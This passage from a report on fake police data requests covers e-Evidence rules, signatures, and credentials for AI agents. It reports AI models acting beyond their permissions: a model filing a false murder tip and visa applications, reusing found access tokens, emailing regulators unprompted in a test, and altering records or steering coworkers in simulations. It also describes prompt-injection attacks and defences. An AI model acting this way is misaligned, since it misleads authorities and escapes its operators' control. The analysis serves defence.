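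Providers have ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. They must hold preserved data for 60 days, and the issuing authority can extend this by 30 days. For some orders for traffic data or message contents, an authority in the provider's country receives the order at the same time and may refuse it. This provides a second check against fake orders, but in an emergency the provider may have to send the data before the authority objects.

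Penalties for ignoring an order can reach 2% of a provider's worldwide turnover. The provider can object that a certificate is incomplete or contains obvious errors, but it can't reopen the investigation behind it. A provider that has eight hours to respond and faces a large fine will be inclined to comply, so it must be able to recognise a genuine order.

### How the exchange system authenticates an order

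Orders should normally arrive through what the Regulation calls a decentralised IT system. Each member state runs its own part, and the parts connect through access points based on e-CODEX, an EU system for exchanging court documents. A provider can log in to a website or connect its own software. After it registers, a national authority gives it login details.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025) sets the technical rules. It requires the system to check the identity of users and connected computers, keep a security log, and give the recipient proof of a message's origin and integrity, using methods such as certificates, signatures and seals. The system carries evidence files of up to 25 megabytes. If a provider sends a larger file another way, it must also send a record that includes the file's hash, so the police can check that they received the same file the provider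 sent.

A provider that receives an order through the system therefore has good evidence that it came from a national authority's account, but less evidence about the individual judge. The Regulation's preamble, reproduced by Lexaris, says only that the use of the EU's legal mechanisms for authenticity "should be considered". An impostor who took over a prosecutor's account inside the system could still send convincing orders. But if companies insisted on orders from the system, buying access to a police mailbox would no longer be enough to send one.

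Companies that receive orders currently can't always insist on getting them through the EU's e-Evidence system. *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching*, an August 2026 article by the law firm Bird & Bird published by Conventus Law, explains that when the system is unavailable, an authority may use the most appropriate alternative, and the same deadlines apply. The article lists eleven member states with implementing laws, six with drafts and ten with nothing public. Before the start date, Italy had not set up its part of the system, according to Portolano Cavallo's *The EU's e-Evidence Package*.

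Many providers are not connected either. *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force*, an article on the news site it-daily, reports that Germany expected about 9,000 to register and that 193 had done so by the deadline. It also reports that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, could receive orders but not yet issue them.

Authorities had started sending orders by late September, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). In late November, prosecutors and judges who specialise in cybercrime met to discuss how they were adapting to the new rules (Eurojust, *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence*, 2026). No figures seem to be public yet on how many orders have been sent or how many were fake.

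The fallback is the weakest part of the design. An impostor can email a certificate to a provider, claim that the system is down and demand an answer within eight hours. The claim would often be plausible because so many countries are still unconnected. The authority has to record any such order in its national system, but the rules don't give the provider a way to look up that record before it answers. The American bill handled this better, with its public list of courts whose systems had failed. European governments could publish a similar list. Until they do, a provider could ask the authority it is registered with whether the sender's country is connected.

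All the member states use JUDEX, software that the Commission developed, although each could have built its own. Providers therefore have only one system to learn, but a serious flaw in JUDEX could affect every country at once. The authorities that use it also have a lot to learn, as the manual that the Commission's justice department wrote for them is 222 pages long (DG JUST, *User Manual for the Reference Implementation Software Competent Authorities Module*, 2026).

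The *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), from the EU's police and judicial cooperation agencies, Europol and Eurojust, shows how police worked before the change. In a 2024 sample, authorities made 303,289 requests to service providers, about 3.5 times as many as in 2018. Emergency requests rose by 32% in a year to 28,608. For sending direct requests, 61% of police officers preferred an online portal and 21% preferred email. Only 8% were very familiar with the new e-Evidence rules, and 40% were not familiar with them. Officers who don't know the new system will probably keep sending emails, and companies will find it hard to treat an email as suspicious while honest officers still send many.

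The Regulation also excludes financial services, so it would not have stopped the Revolut fraud. It does not apply to requests within one country, and authorities can still use older procedures alongside it. Denmark does not take part.

### Seals and identities for organisations

A court order needs to show both which institution issued it and which person approved it. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification, only a human being can create an electronic signature, and an organisation uses an *electronic seal* instead. Both use the same mathematics, but the certificate behind a seal names the organisation.

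An electronic signature alone guarantees little, because the EU's eIDAS regulation defines it as any electronic data that a person attaches to a document to sign it, so even a typed name can count. An *advanced* signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory and reveal later changes to the document. A *qualified* signature also requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider. A company that asks for signed orders should therefore specify a qualified signature or seal.

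Courts would do well to use both a seal and the judge's own signature. A seal stays valid when a judge retires, and a clerk's system can apply it to thousands of documents automatically. But because sealing is automatic, anyone who breaks into the system can seal whatever they like. If the judge also signs with a separate device, the intruder needs that device too.

Outside the EU, the closest equivalent is the *verifiable legal entity identifier* (vLEI). Regulators created the ordinary legal entity identifier, a 20-character code, after the 2008 financial crisis to track which companies were trading with each other. The vLEI is a digitally signed version. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the codes, approves issuers, who check organisations and give them credentials. People in an organisation can also hold credentials for their roles, such as finance director.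 A recipient can follow the signatures from the person back to the foundation.

This could help with changed bank details. A supplier's finance director could sign the new account number, and the customer's software could check that the supplier had given that person the role. It would help less with police requests. Few police forces have a reason to hold an identifier, because they don't usually trade in financial markets. Proof that someone is a detective in Ohio also doesn't show that the detective is entitled to the records. The same gap exists for AI agents. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that credentials can show that someone authorised an agent but not under what legal authority it acts.

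### Why a file's history is not enough

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes technology companies and news organisations, has developed a standard for another kind of signed record, used for images, video and documents. A camera or editing program attaches a signed list of what happened to the file, such as when the camera took the picture, which program cropped it and whether an AI tool generated part of it. A hash ties the list to the file, so later changes show up.

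C2PA helps people judge whether a photograph is what it appears to be, but it can't show whether an order is genuine. Suppose an impostor prints a fake warrant, photographs it with a camera that supports the standard and sends the picture to a phone company. The C2PA record would correctly show that a real camera took the photograph that morning and that nobody has edited it, even though the warrant is fake. Conversely, a genuine order might be marked as involving AI because a clerk drafted it with an AI tool, and that would be no reason to reject it.

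A missing C2PA record proves little, because many programs delete these records when they save or send a file. A reviewer could reasonably use C2PA to examine a photograph offered to support a request, such as a picture of an injured person, but only a court's signature can show that a court issued the order.

### Small agencies, stolen keys and foreign police

A rule requiring digital signatures on warrants would apply to courts. To protect subpoenas and emergency requests, prosecutors and police would have to sign too. It is unrealistic to expect thousands of tiny police agencies to look after their own signing keys.

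Each state could instead sign on behalf of its agencies. Some European forces already send requests through a *single point of contact*, a specialist unit that handles them for a whole force or country. Europol and Eurojust found that these units helped requests succeed and that officers were widely satisfied with them. If every American state had such a unit, a phone company would need to recognise about 50 keys plus those of federal agencies. The unit could also refuse requests that did not match an open case, a check that signatures alone do not provide. However, a thief who stole a state's key could impersonate every police force in that state.

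A central signing service, like the one in the 2021 bill, reduces the risk that a small court will lose its key, but an impostor who phished a clerk's login could use the service to sign a fake order without having the key. The service therefore needs the same phishing-resistant login that police mailboxes need. It should also notify the court each time it signs something in the court's name.

Revocation only works if recipients check for it. Web browsers have often allowed a connection when they could not reach the revocation service, because users would otherwise complain. A company asked to release someone's location should instead wait or call the court, since an attacker might be blocking the service.

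Foreign police are harder to include. As adopted in 2014, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014*, the eIDAS law, treated signature services from outside the EU as equivalent to qualified ones only if the EU had an agreement with the country. A Brazilian or Kenyan officer with a real emergency may have no signature that an American or European company can check. If the company refuses every request without one, it will sometimes refuse that officer. If it makes an exception for foreign police, impostors will pose as them, using the foreign police mailboxes already on sale.

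Companies can at least keep the exception for foreign agencies narrow. T-Mobile receives so few requests from abroad that its staff could call back every agency that sends one. A company that receives many more could ask foreign police to go through an authority in the company's own country that can sign, although this may take too long in urgent cases.

A valid signature can also make reviewers less careful, as genuine accounts did at Discord and Revolut. A green tick beside a court's name would be more persuasive than a familiar email address, and reviewers who had seen thousands of genuine requests marked this way would have little reason to look further. A thief with a court's signing key might get a request past a reviewer who would have questioned it if it had come by email.

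Companies can design the screen to discourage this. Instead of "valid", it could display the court's name, the time of signing and a reminder that nobody has checked the reason for the request. It could also keep flagging unusual requests, signed or not, such as a rural court's sudden request for the records of 300 people in other states.

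## What if an AI agent sends the request, or reviews it?

Signatures and call-backs rely on a person having decided to send the request. AI agents now fill in forms and write emails on their own, and in 2026 some sent false information to public bodies although nobody intended to deceive. An honest organisation can give its agent proof of who the agent works for and what it is allowed to request. Companies may also use AI to review incoming requests. This could help them spot fakes, but impostors could try to manipulate the AI through the documents they submit.

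### False messages without a fraudster

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen a person matching the description near the street named on the page. The page did not include a description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

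Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

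The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide detective. Officials have not explained why. The filter may have reacted to the empty fields, the wording or something else. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police say it told them on 7 October. Officers then found it in the website's records. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic believes that the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That explanation fits the task, but the tip would still have misled a detective who read it. The department could not have solved this problem by requiring identification, because police tip lines have to accept anonymous messages from witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

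Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, says that some of the incidents it covers involved websites of unnamed federal, state and local agencies. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one of these incidents, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

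The website was probably the State Department's. According to a department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), an Anthropic model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form. The department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems. The White House nevertheless called Anthropic's use of government and other systems "fraudulent" and said AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately. It did not say what would happen to companies that failed to.

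An agent can also contact the authorities with a sincere report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a simulated test in which the model worked for an invented drug company and found evidence that the company was falsifying trial data. Its instructions were to act boldly in line with its values. Without being asked, it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration and other regulators to report the fraud, though no regulator received anything because the test was simulated. In a real case, the message would have come from a genuine company account and might have been accurate, but nobody at the company would have approved it.

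More recent simulations by Anthropic have looked at agents that alter records or steer a human coworker against a user's instructions. If an agent talked a coworker into approving a request, the approval would be genuine, and the coworker would confirm it if the recipient called.

| Case | Did anyone intend to deceive? | What could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| False murder tip, 2026 | Apparently not | A rule against submitting forms on real websites |
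| Visa applications, 2026 | Apparently not | Software that stopped the model before submission |
| Emails to regulators in a 2025 test | No | Human approval of messages to outsiders |
| Fake police request to Charter, 2025 | Yes | A call to the real police force |

The organisation that runs the agent could have prevented the first three by changing the agent's instructions or limiting its tools. It has good reason to, since it doesn't want its agent to send false tips. Anthropic says it has built tools that blocked all the incidents it described in tests, and has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring works. But blocking known incidents is weak evidence that the tools would catch a new kind.

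None of this would restrain the group that deceived Charter, because a fraudster wants the false request to arrive. The recipient therefore has to check it.

### Why an agent is hard to identify

A police officer is one person with one employer and usually a badge number, but an AI agent's operator can run fifty copies of it at once. If all fifty share a key, a signature shows only that one of the copies, or someone who stole the key, sent the request. The copies may also have different instructions. Knowing that a request came from Claude or ChatGPT does little to establish who sent it or why, because millions of people use the same models for different purposes.

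A false request is also harder to trace to a person when it was signed with an agent's key. The police can question an officer whose signature is on the request, but with an agent, somebody has to work out who set it up, who gave it the task and what it read along the way. The agent may have held the right key and still have sent something its user never wanted, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Philadelphia.

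A request may also pass through several systems. An officer might type an instruction into case-management software, which passes it to an agent. That agent might hand part of the job to a second agent, which logs in to a request portal. If each system uses its own login, the phone company sees only the portal account. It can't tell whether an officer asked for this subscriber's records or one of the agents made a mistake.

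### One officer, one case, one day

A *delegation credential* is a signed statement that an AI agent acts for a named person or organization, within stated limits. Suppose a detective in a county sheriff's office has a subpoena for the name and address linked to one telephone number, and wants an agent to send it and collect the answer. Three signatures connect the sheriff's office to the request.

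| Signed by | Statement | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff's office | This public key belongs to Detective Lee, who may request subscriber records and may use an agent to do so | Until the end of the year; subscriber records only; the agent may not pass the task on |
| Detective Lee | The agent with this public key may act for me in case 1184 | Today only; one telephone number; one phone company; answers go to the office's records desk |
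| Agent | Please supply the name and address for this number under the attached subpoena | This request only, with the time and a random number |

The phone company's software checks the credentials before a reviewer sees the request:

1. It checks the signature of the sheriff's office, using a key that it already trusts or that a trusted body has certified.
2. It takes Lee's public key from the office's statement and uses it to check Lee's signature.
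3. It takes the agent's public key from Lee's statement and uses it to check the signature on the request. This also shows that the sender holds the agent's private key and hasn't merely copied the credentials.
4. It compares the request with every limit. The request has to fall within what the office allowed Lee and what Lee allowed the agent.
5. It asks the sheriff's office whether it has revoked Lee's authority, and checks whether Lee has cancelled the agent's.
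6. It checks that it hasn't seen the random number before, so that nobody can resend an old request.

A reviewer then examines the subpoena as usual, because the credentials show who may carry the demand but don't replace it.

If the agent also asks for a month of location history, the request fails at step 4 because Lee allowed it to ask only for a name and address. The request would fail even if Lee had granted access to location history, because the office allowed Lee to request only subscriber records, and nobody can pass on more authority than they have. If the sheriff suspends Lee, revoking the one statement that authorises Lee also disables every agent that Lee authorised.

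These limits make theft much less useful. A thief with a stolen police mailbox can ask any company about any customer until somebody notices. With this agent's key, the thief could ask only one company about one number, and the answer would go to the sheriff's records desk. The credential would expire at midnight even if nobody noticed the theft.

The weak point is Lee's own login. An impostor who can sign as Lee can authorise his own agent, and every check will pass. Lee therefore needs a phishing-resistant login, and the device should show the telephone number and the limits before Lee signs. But a detective who approves forty agents a day may stop reading what each one is allowed to do.

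### What current methods can do

No single standard in common use covers the whole example, but existing ones cover parts of it.

| Method | How it works | What the phone company would learn | What it would not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificate | A system checks where a program is running and gives it a short-lived certificate | The program runs on the sheriff's servers | Which officer and which case are involved |
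| OAuth delegation | A login service gives a program a token with limited access on a person's behalf | A particular officer let a particular program act | Whether to trust a login service run by an unfamiliar agency |
| Signed web request | A program signs the messages it sends to a website | Which organisation runs the agent | Whom the agent is acting for |
| Verifiable credential | An issuer signs a statement that the holder can show to others | The officer's role and the agent's limits | Whether the issuer had the right to grant them |

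OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets people connect apps to their accounts without sharing passwords. A 2020 extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, allows a token to identify both the person and the program acting for them. The token can also list programs that handled the task earlier, but under the standard, recipients must ignore those earlier programs when deciding whether to allow access. If the officer's agent passed the job to another agent, the phone company would have a record of the chain but couldn't use the standard to enforce limits at each step.

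Many tokens also work for whoever holds them. Bot Mutiny describes another incident that Anthropic disclosed, in which Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind it. Nothing in the tokens tied the requests to the map. Tying a token to a private key, as the agent's request does in step 3, makes a copied token useless without the key. OAuth has an optional extension for this.

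OpenAI, for example, already signs the requests that its ChatGPT agent makes to websites, so a site can recognise the agent and decide what to let it do. A site could also use these signatures to help enforce a rule that no agent may fill in a particular form. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had signed its requests, the Philadelphia police could have rejected its false tip and still accepted anonymous tips from people.

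Verifiable credentials come closest to fitting the example because they can specify a person's role and an agent's limits, and the holder can present them to a company that has no account with the issuer. But a phone company would still have to recognise the issuer, as it does with email domains, and state signing units would help with that too.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on AI agents' identities in early 2026. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how organisations could use existing standards, such as OAuth and workload certificates, to identify agents, limit what they may do and record their actions. NIST also launched a wider initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026.

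The proposed project focuses on agents that organisations use for their own work. This is an easier problem than authenticating police requests, because one employer controls the agents, the login service and the systems the agents access. A police request passes between two institutions, and no single body can decide which credentials are valid for both.

### What tests of new proposals found

Researchers have proposed ways to fill the gaps and built prototypes of some. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) describes tokens that contain a hash of an agent's instructions, tools and settings. If someone changes the instructions, the hash no longer matches, so an altered copy can't pass for the original. The prototype blocked replayed requests, impersonation and requests beyond the agent's limits, and added less than a millisecond of delay.

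Delay is therefore unlikely to stop a phone company from checking credentials. The security result is weaker evidence because the attacks came from the system's designer, not an outsider trying to break it. A hash of the instructions also can't show whether they are sensible, and the hash of Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions would still have matched when it submitted the false tip.

Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, built a system in which agents showed each other credentials before cooperating. It worked, but ran into problems when the language model alone controlled the security procedure. A model can skip a step or accept an excuse. In the example of Detective Lee, ordinary software should therefore make all six checks, and no agent should be able to bypass any of them.

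Neither prototype involved police forces or phone companies, so the results don't show whether officers would set sensible limits, how often a credential would wrongly block a real request, or how quickly a small agency would revoke a stolen key.

### A fraudster's agent need not declare itself

An impostor's AI agent can send an ordinary email or log in to a portal with a stolen password, without presenting a delegation credential or revealing that it is an AI. The request will look to the recipient as if a person sent it. Delegation credentials stop impostors only where recipients refuse requests that lack them, or at least check those requests more strictly.

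Suppose 90% of genuine subpoenas arrive with valid credentials, but a company treats the other 10% as it does now. If its current checks miss one fake in ten, an impostor who sends no credential will still succeed one time in ten. The credentials will make genuine requests easier to verify, but they won't stop any more of these fakes.

The company could instead use the credentials to decide whom to call. At Verizon, calling only about the 10% of requests without credentials would cut the calls from about 86 hours a day to under nine. That is roughly one person's work, so the company could call about every such request. This approach works only if credentials are widely used, though, and small agencies have little reason to adopt them while companies accept requests without them.

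Declared identities can help with accidents, though, even on a channel that has to stay open to strangers, because an honest operator's agent will identify itself if the operator has set it up to. They would also help people discover accidents sooner. If the false tip had carried a signature naming Anthropic, the Philadelphia police could have contacted the company in July, instead of learning about the tip in October.

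### What an AI reviewer could catch

A company that receives 1,000 legal demands a day can't expect a reviewer to remember them all. Software can compare each request with everything the company has received before. In the known cases, it could have looked for:

- a sender's address at a free email provider, as in Glauner's request to Verizon
- a police domain created the same day, as in the attempt to register with Kodex under a fake Mercer Island address
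- a large number of customers in several countries, all requested by one provincial office, as at Revolut
- a document identical to an earlier one except for the telephone number.

Simple rules could catch most of these without a language model. A model would be more useful for reading the text, where it could flag a warrant naming a court that doesn't cover the county where the crime supposedly happened, or a request in which a detective describes a kidnapping but asks for six months of old messages.

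The software would still flag far more genuine demands than fakes. Suppose one in 1,000 demands is fake and the software flags 90% of fakes and 2% of genuine demands. On an average day it would flag about 20 genuine demands and 0.9 fakes, so about one flagged demand in 23 would be fake. Checking every flagged demand by phone, at ten minutes each, would take about three and a half hours. That is a small amount of work, but reviewers would have to keep making the calls even though most flagged demands would be genuine.

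If the company also let the software approve every request it didn't flag, about 36 fakes a year would go through without human review, on the same assumptions. Some of them might have fooled a person too, but an impostor's agent could also learn from the software's answers, sending small variations of a rejected request until one succeeded. A human reviewer who rejects a request may remember the sender.

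A shared product would make that worse. If ten companies used the same screening software, a request that fooled it at one would probably fool it at all ten. The companies could reduce the risk by sharing reports of rejected requests, as Kodex's customers partly do, and by setting some of their own rules.

### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the document it is reading as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. A document can therefore contain text that the model treats as an instruction, a problem known as *prompt injection*. A person might never see this text, because it can be white on a white background, in a tiny font, or in a part of the file that isn't displayed.

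People have already tried this on AI tools that review research papers. In July 2025 Nikkei found 17 research manuscripts containing hidden instructions to AI tools, most of them meant to get a favourable review. The lead authors came from 14 universities and other institutions. If professional researchers with reputations to lose will do this, criminals who want a phone company's records probably will too.

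The damage a hidden instruction could do depends on what the AI can do. If it only summarises a subpoena for a reviewer, the summary might not mention that a signature is missing. If it can look up customers and send their records, a single document might get it to release those records without the impostor having to deceive a person.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email and bank accounts, and on 629 cases in which some of the text the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a program to detect attacks cut the rate to 8%.

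Newer models may do better, but fixed tests like this can also understate the danger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. An impostor with an agent can adapt in the same way, so a company shouldn't rely on a detector alone.

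Limiting what the AI can do is more promising. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues split the work between two models, one that plans the steps from the user's request without seeing the untrusted document, and another that reads the document but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks steps that break the rules. The system completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

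A company could apply a simpler version of the same idea to police requests. The AI would read the document and fill in a fixed form with the court, case number, phone number and records requested. It would have no access to customer data. Other software would check the form against the rules, and a person would compare it with the document before releasing anything. Hidden text in the document could still make the AI enter the wrong phone number, but it couldn't make the AI send the records.

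The company could also turn each document into an image and have the AI read only that. Most invisible text would then disappear, and the AI would see roughly what the reviewer sees. Small print would survive, so the reviewer would still have to look at the original. A court's signature would also help, because an outsider couldn't add hidden text to a signed warrant without invalidating the signature. But anyone could still add hidden text to the covering email or to unsigned attachments.

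The same weakness could affect call-backs. A police records desk might use an AI to answer companies that ask whether a request is genuine. If that AI reads the message and decides how to reply, an impostor who writes to it first might persuade it to record a case that doesn't exist. The AI should only be able to look up the case file and return what is there. The agent that sends requests also shouldn't be able to write the entries that confirm them. Otherwise, a mistake like the one in Philadelphia would produce both a false request and a record that appeared to support it.

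## How should an emergency request be handled when there is no time to check?

Calling an agency back takes time, and in an emergency a delay can be fatal. If police are looking for a kidnapped child, a phone's location may be useless an hour later. But releasing data to an impostor can endanger someone too. The woman whose records Verizon gave to Robert Glauner told 404 Media that he had even harassed her daughter's therapist, and that the episode had worsened her post-traumatic stress.

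Reviewers can't avoid both mistakes every time, but a company can reduce the harm by deciding in advance what to release at once, what to hold back and whom to tell.

### How many emergency requests companies receive

Apple and Meta now receive far more emergency requests than they did around the time impostors deceived them in 2021. Apple received 3,343 worldwide in the second half of 2025, almost three times as many as in the second half of 2020. Meta received 21,700 in the first half of 2021 and, according to the chart-publishing site Voronoi, about 46,000 in the first half of 2025.

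| Company | Period | Emergency requests | Share for which it released data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | July to December 2025 | 3,343 | 79% |
| Meta | January to June 2025 | About 46,000 | 79% of requests of all kinds |
| Google | January to June 2024 | No separate figure | 82% of all 236,520 requests |
| AT&T | July to December 2021 | Nearly 19,000 | About 95% |
| Snapchat, US requests only | July to December 2021 | 2,085 | 59% |

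The Google figures come from its *Global requests for user information*, which combines emergency requests with all other kinds. KrebsOnSecurity compiled the older figures for AT&T and Snapchat. Meta has postponed its figures for the second half of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Apple rejected or challenged 258 of the emergency requests it received (8%) and released nothing for another 433 for other reasons, such as having no matching data. It rejected or challenged 10% of American requests but only 2% of British ones. British police send data requests through specialist units, which may explain part of the difference.

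Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the US share of requests as 6%, which works out to about 4,900. Roughly nine in ten requests therefore came from police forces abroad, which an American company will usually find harder to call back.

None of these figures counts fake requests. The closest is from Kodex, where about 30% of emergency requests failed a second check in the year to late 2024, but some of those were probably genuine.

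Getting someone at the agency to answer in time is a bigger obstacle to checking than staffing the calls. At ten minutes a call, Apple would need about three hours of work a day to call back about every emergency request, and Verizon about 32 hours.

### The threat to a concert in Rio

In Rio de Janeiro in 2025, Commander Alesandro Gonçalves Barreto got emergency data from Discord even though Kodex had restricted the police domain because of malicious activity. Kodex says the data helped prevent an attack on a Lady Gaga concert attended by 2.5 million people.

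Kodex could make an exception for Barreto because it had already verified him as an individual. If Discord had trusted every request from the Rio police domain, a hacker with a stolen mailbox could also have obtained data, while refusing them all would have turned Barreto away.

The account of Kodex's role in the case comes from Kodex itself, which published Barreto's praise in a report that promotes its service. The case study doesn't support the claim in the report's introduction that compromised police credentials "nearly enabled" a terrorist attack, because it describes no attacker using the credentials to plan or carry out anything. It also omits how long the restrictions delayed Barreto.

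Even so, the case is a good argument for verifying officers before an emergency, because a company that waits until a request arrives has to choose between a quick check and a reliable one.

### One request at 2:40 in the morning

Suppose a phone company receives an emergency request from the address of a small sheriff's office. A deputy writes that a 15-year-old girl has left home after telling a friend that she plans to kill herself. He asks for her phone's current location, her subscriber details, and a month of call records and text messages. The reviewer calls the main number the company has on file for the sheriff and reaches a recorded message.

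1. The reviewer releases only what can help tonight, which is the phone's location. Instead of emailing it to the deputy, the reviewer phones the emergency dispatchers for the area where the phone is, and tells them that nobody has confirmed the report.
2. The company saves a copy of the other records but doesn't release them.
3. It tells the sheriff's office about the request, using a different address and phone number from the ones in the email.
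4. It asks the office for a subpoena or warrant within 48 hours. If no crime is involved, it accepts a written statement from a supervisor whom it has reached independently.
5. It tells the subscriber what it released as soon as the danger has passed and the law allows.
6. It logs the request, the data it released, the people it contacted and their answers. Someone who didn't handle the request reviews the log.

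The first step protects the girl whether or not the deputy is real. A patrol car can reach her without the deputy seeing her location first, so he learns nothing if he is an impostor. The dispatchers may also know whether the sheriff is looking for a missing teenager. An impostor could still use the company to send police to someone's home, as in a swatting attack, so the reviewer has to make clear that the report is unconfirmed.

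The least data needed in an emergency is sometimes a name rather than a location. In a Georgia case, police wanted a phone company's records to help identify a suspect who was at large after a double killing the day before. The company would have had to release a name, and it could have sent the name to an address already on file.

The second step adds little work for police, because companies already save records for them. US agencies may ask Apple to keep a copy of an account's data for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request once. Apple received 10,072 such preservation requests worldwide in the second half of 2025. However, preservation covers only information that exists at the time of the request, according to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, so it can't replace live location data.

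The fourth step uses the same 48-hour limit as the EU's e-Evidence rules. The company should check the document with the court or prosecutor, since an impostor who forged the first request can also forge a warrant. If no valid document arrives in time, the company should treat the request as a probable fake, warn the subscriber immediately and suspend the sender.

That would be much faster than current practice. Apple waits 90 days to tell customers about an emergency disclosure. Google might not notify the user in an emergency, but promises to tell them if it learns that the emergency has passed. A company that never follows up may never learn this, and the 48-hour deadline would give it a reason to ask.

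### What these steps would have changed

Charter sent a video game player's home address to an impostor within minutes, while Revolut released data on about 680 customers over several months.

| Step | Charter, 2025 | Revolut, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release the least data | Could have kept the address from the impostor if Charter had sent it to dispatchers | Would have protected passport copies, selfies and transaction histories, which few emergencies require |
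| Hold the rest | Would have protected the phone numbers and email address | Would have protected most of the data |
| Notify the agency | The real police force could have exposed the fake, but perhaps only after the release | The prefecture could have disowned the first request, if the notice went to someone the hackers couldn't impersonate |
| Require legal documents | The impostor would have had to forge an order that survived a check with the court | The same |
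| Tell the user | The player could have taken precautions | Early victims could have complained and so protected later ones |
| Log and review | Might have linked the request to others from the same group | Would have shown one provincial office asking about customers in several countries |

Steps taken after a release would have helped Revolut's customers much more than Charter's. Once an impostor has a home address, nobody can take it back, so when there is a single target, protection depends almost entirely on what the company releases first and to whom. When an impostor keeps returning for more data, even a slow check can prevent most of the loss.

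Revolut may not have needed an emergency procedure at all, since it had months in which to make an ordinary call-back.

### When should a company release data without checking?

Let *p* be the chance that a request is fake, *R* the harm of refusing a genuine request and *A* the harm of accepting a fake one. If the company can only release or refuse, releasing does less expected harm when:

p × A < (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p < R ÷ (R + A)

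Suppose the data decides whether someone lives in one of every 50 genuine emergencies, so refusing 1,000 genuine requests would lead to 20 deaths. Suppose also that accepting 1,000 fake requests does as much harm as 10 deaths, mostly through stalking, extortion and swatting. On these assumptions, the reviewer should release the data even if the request is probably fake, as long as the chance that it is fake is below 67% (20 ÷ 30).

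That uncomfortable conclusion follows from allowing only two choices, so the next table adds two more. It assumes that staged release, the procedure above, slightly delays genuine rescues but prevents most of the harm from fake requests. Calling first and waiting for an answer delays rescues more but stops nine fakes in ten. All the numbers are invented to show the method. Harm is measured in deaths or their equivalent per 1,000 requests.

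| Response | All requests genuine | All requests fake | 1% fake | 15% fake | 50% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything at once | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Staged release | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Call first and wait | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Refuse | 20 | 0 | 19.8 | 17.0 | 10.0 |

Releasing everything does the least harm when fewer than 11% of requests are fake. Staged release is best between 11% and 50%, and calling first is best above that. Refusing outright makes sense only when the reviewer is about 95% sure that the request is fake.

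The result depends heavily on how much staged release slows a rescue. If the delay leads to one death in 10,000 genuine requests instead of one in 1,000, staged release is better than full release once about 1.2% of requests are fake. A company that can reach dispatchers quickly should switch to staged release at a much lower share of fake requests than one that can't. Nobody seems to have published how often emergency data saves a life, so a company would have to estimate *R* from its own follow-up with police.

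A reviewer can apply the same method to a single request. A first-time sender whose domain is one day old is very likely to be an impostor, so the reviewer should call first. A request from an officer the company has verified and dealt with for years can go through at once. The company should still hold back a month of old text messages, because they will rarely save anyone in the emergency and *R* is therefore close to zero for that part of the request.

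If AI agents raise the share of fakes from 1% to 15%, the table's best response shifts from full release to staged release.

### What the law encourages companies to do

If a company refuses a genuine request and someone dies, the family and the press will probably find out. If it accepts a fake one, it may never know. It therefore has a reason to release data more readily than it would if it weighed both harms equally.

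US law also protects companies that act in good faith. The leading emergency case began with a house fire in Louisiana in August 2014. At 3 pm, more than eight hours after the fire, a detective phoned Verizon and said he needed a suspect's locations from earlier that day, not his current location. On Verizon's form he ticked a box for danger of death or serious injury and wrote that the house "was set on fire with victims inside". Verizon sent the suspect's identity, locations, and call and text details from three days before the fire until about 4:15 pm.

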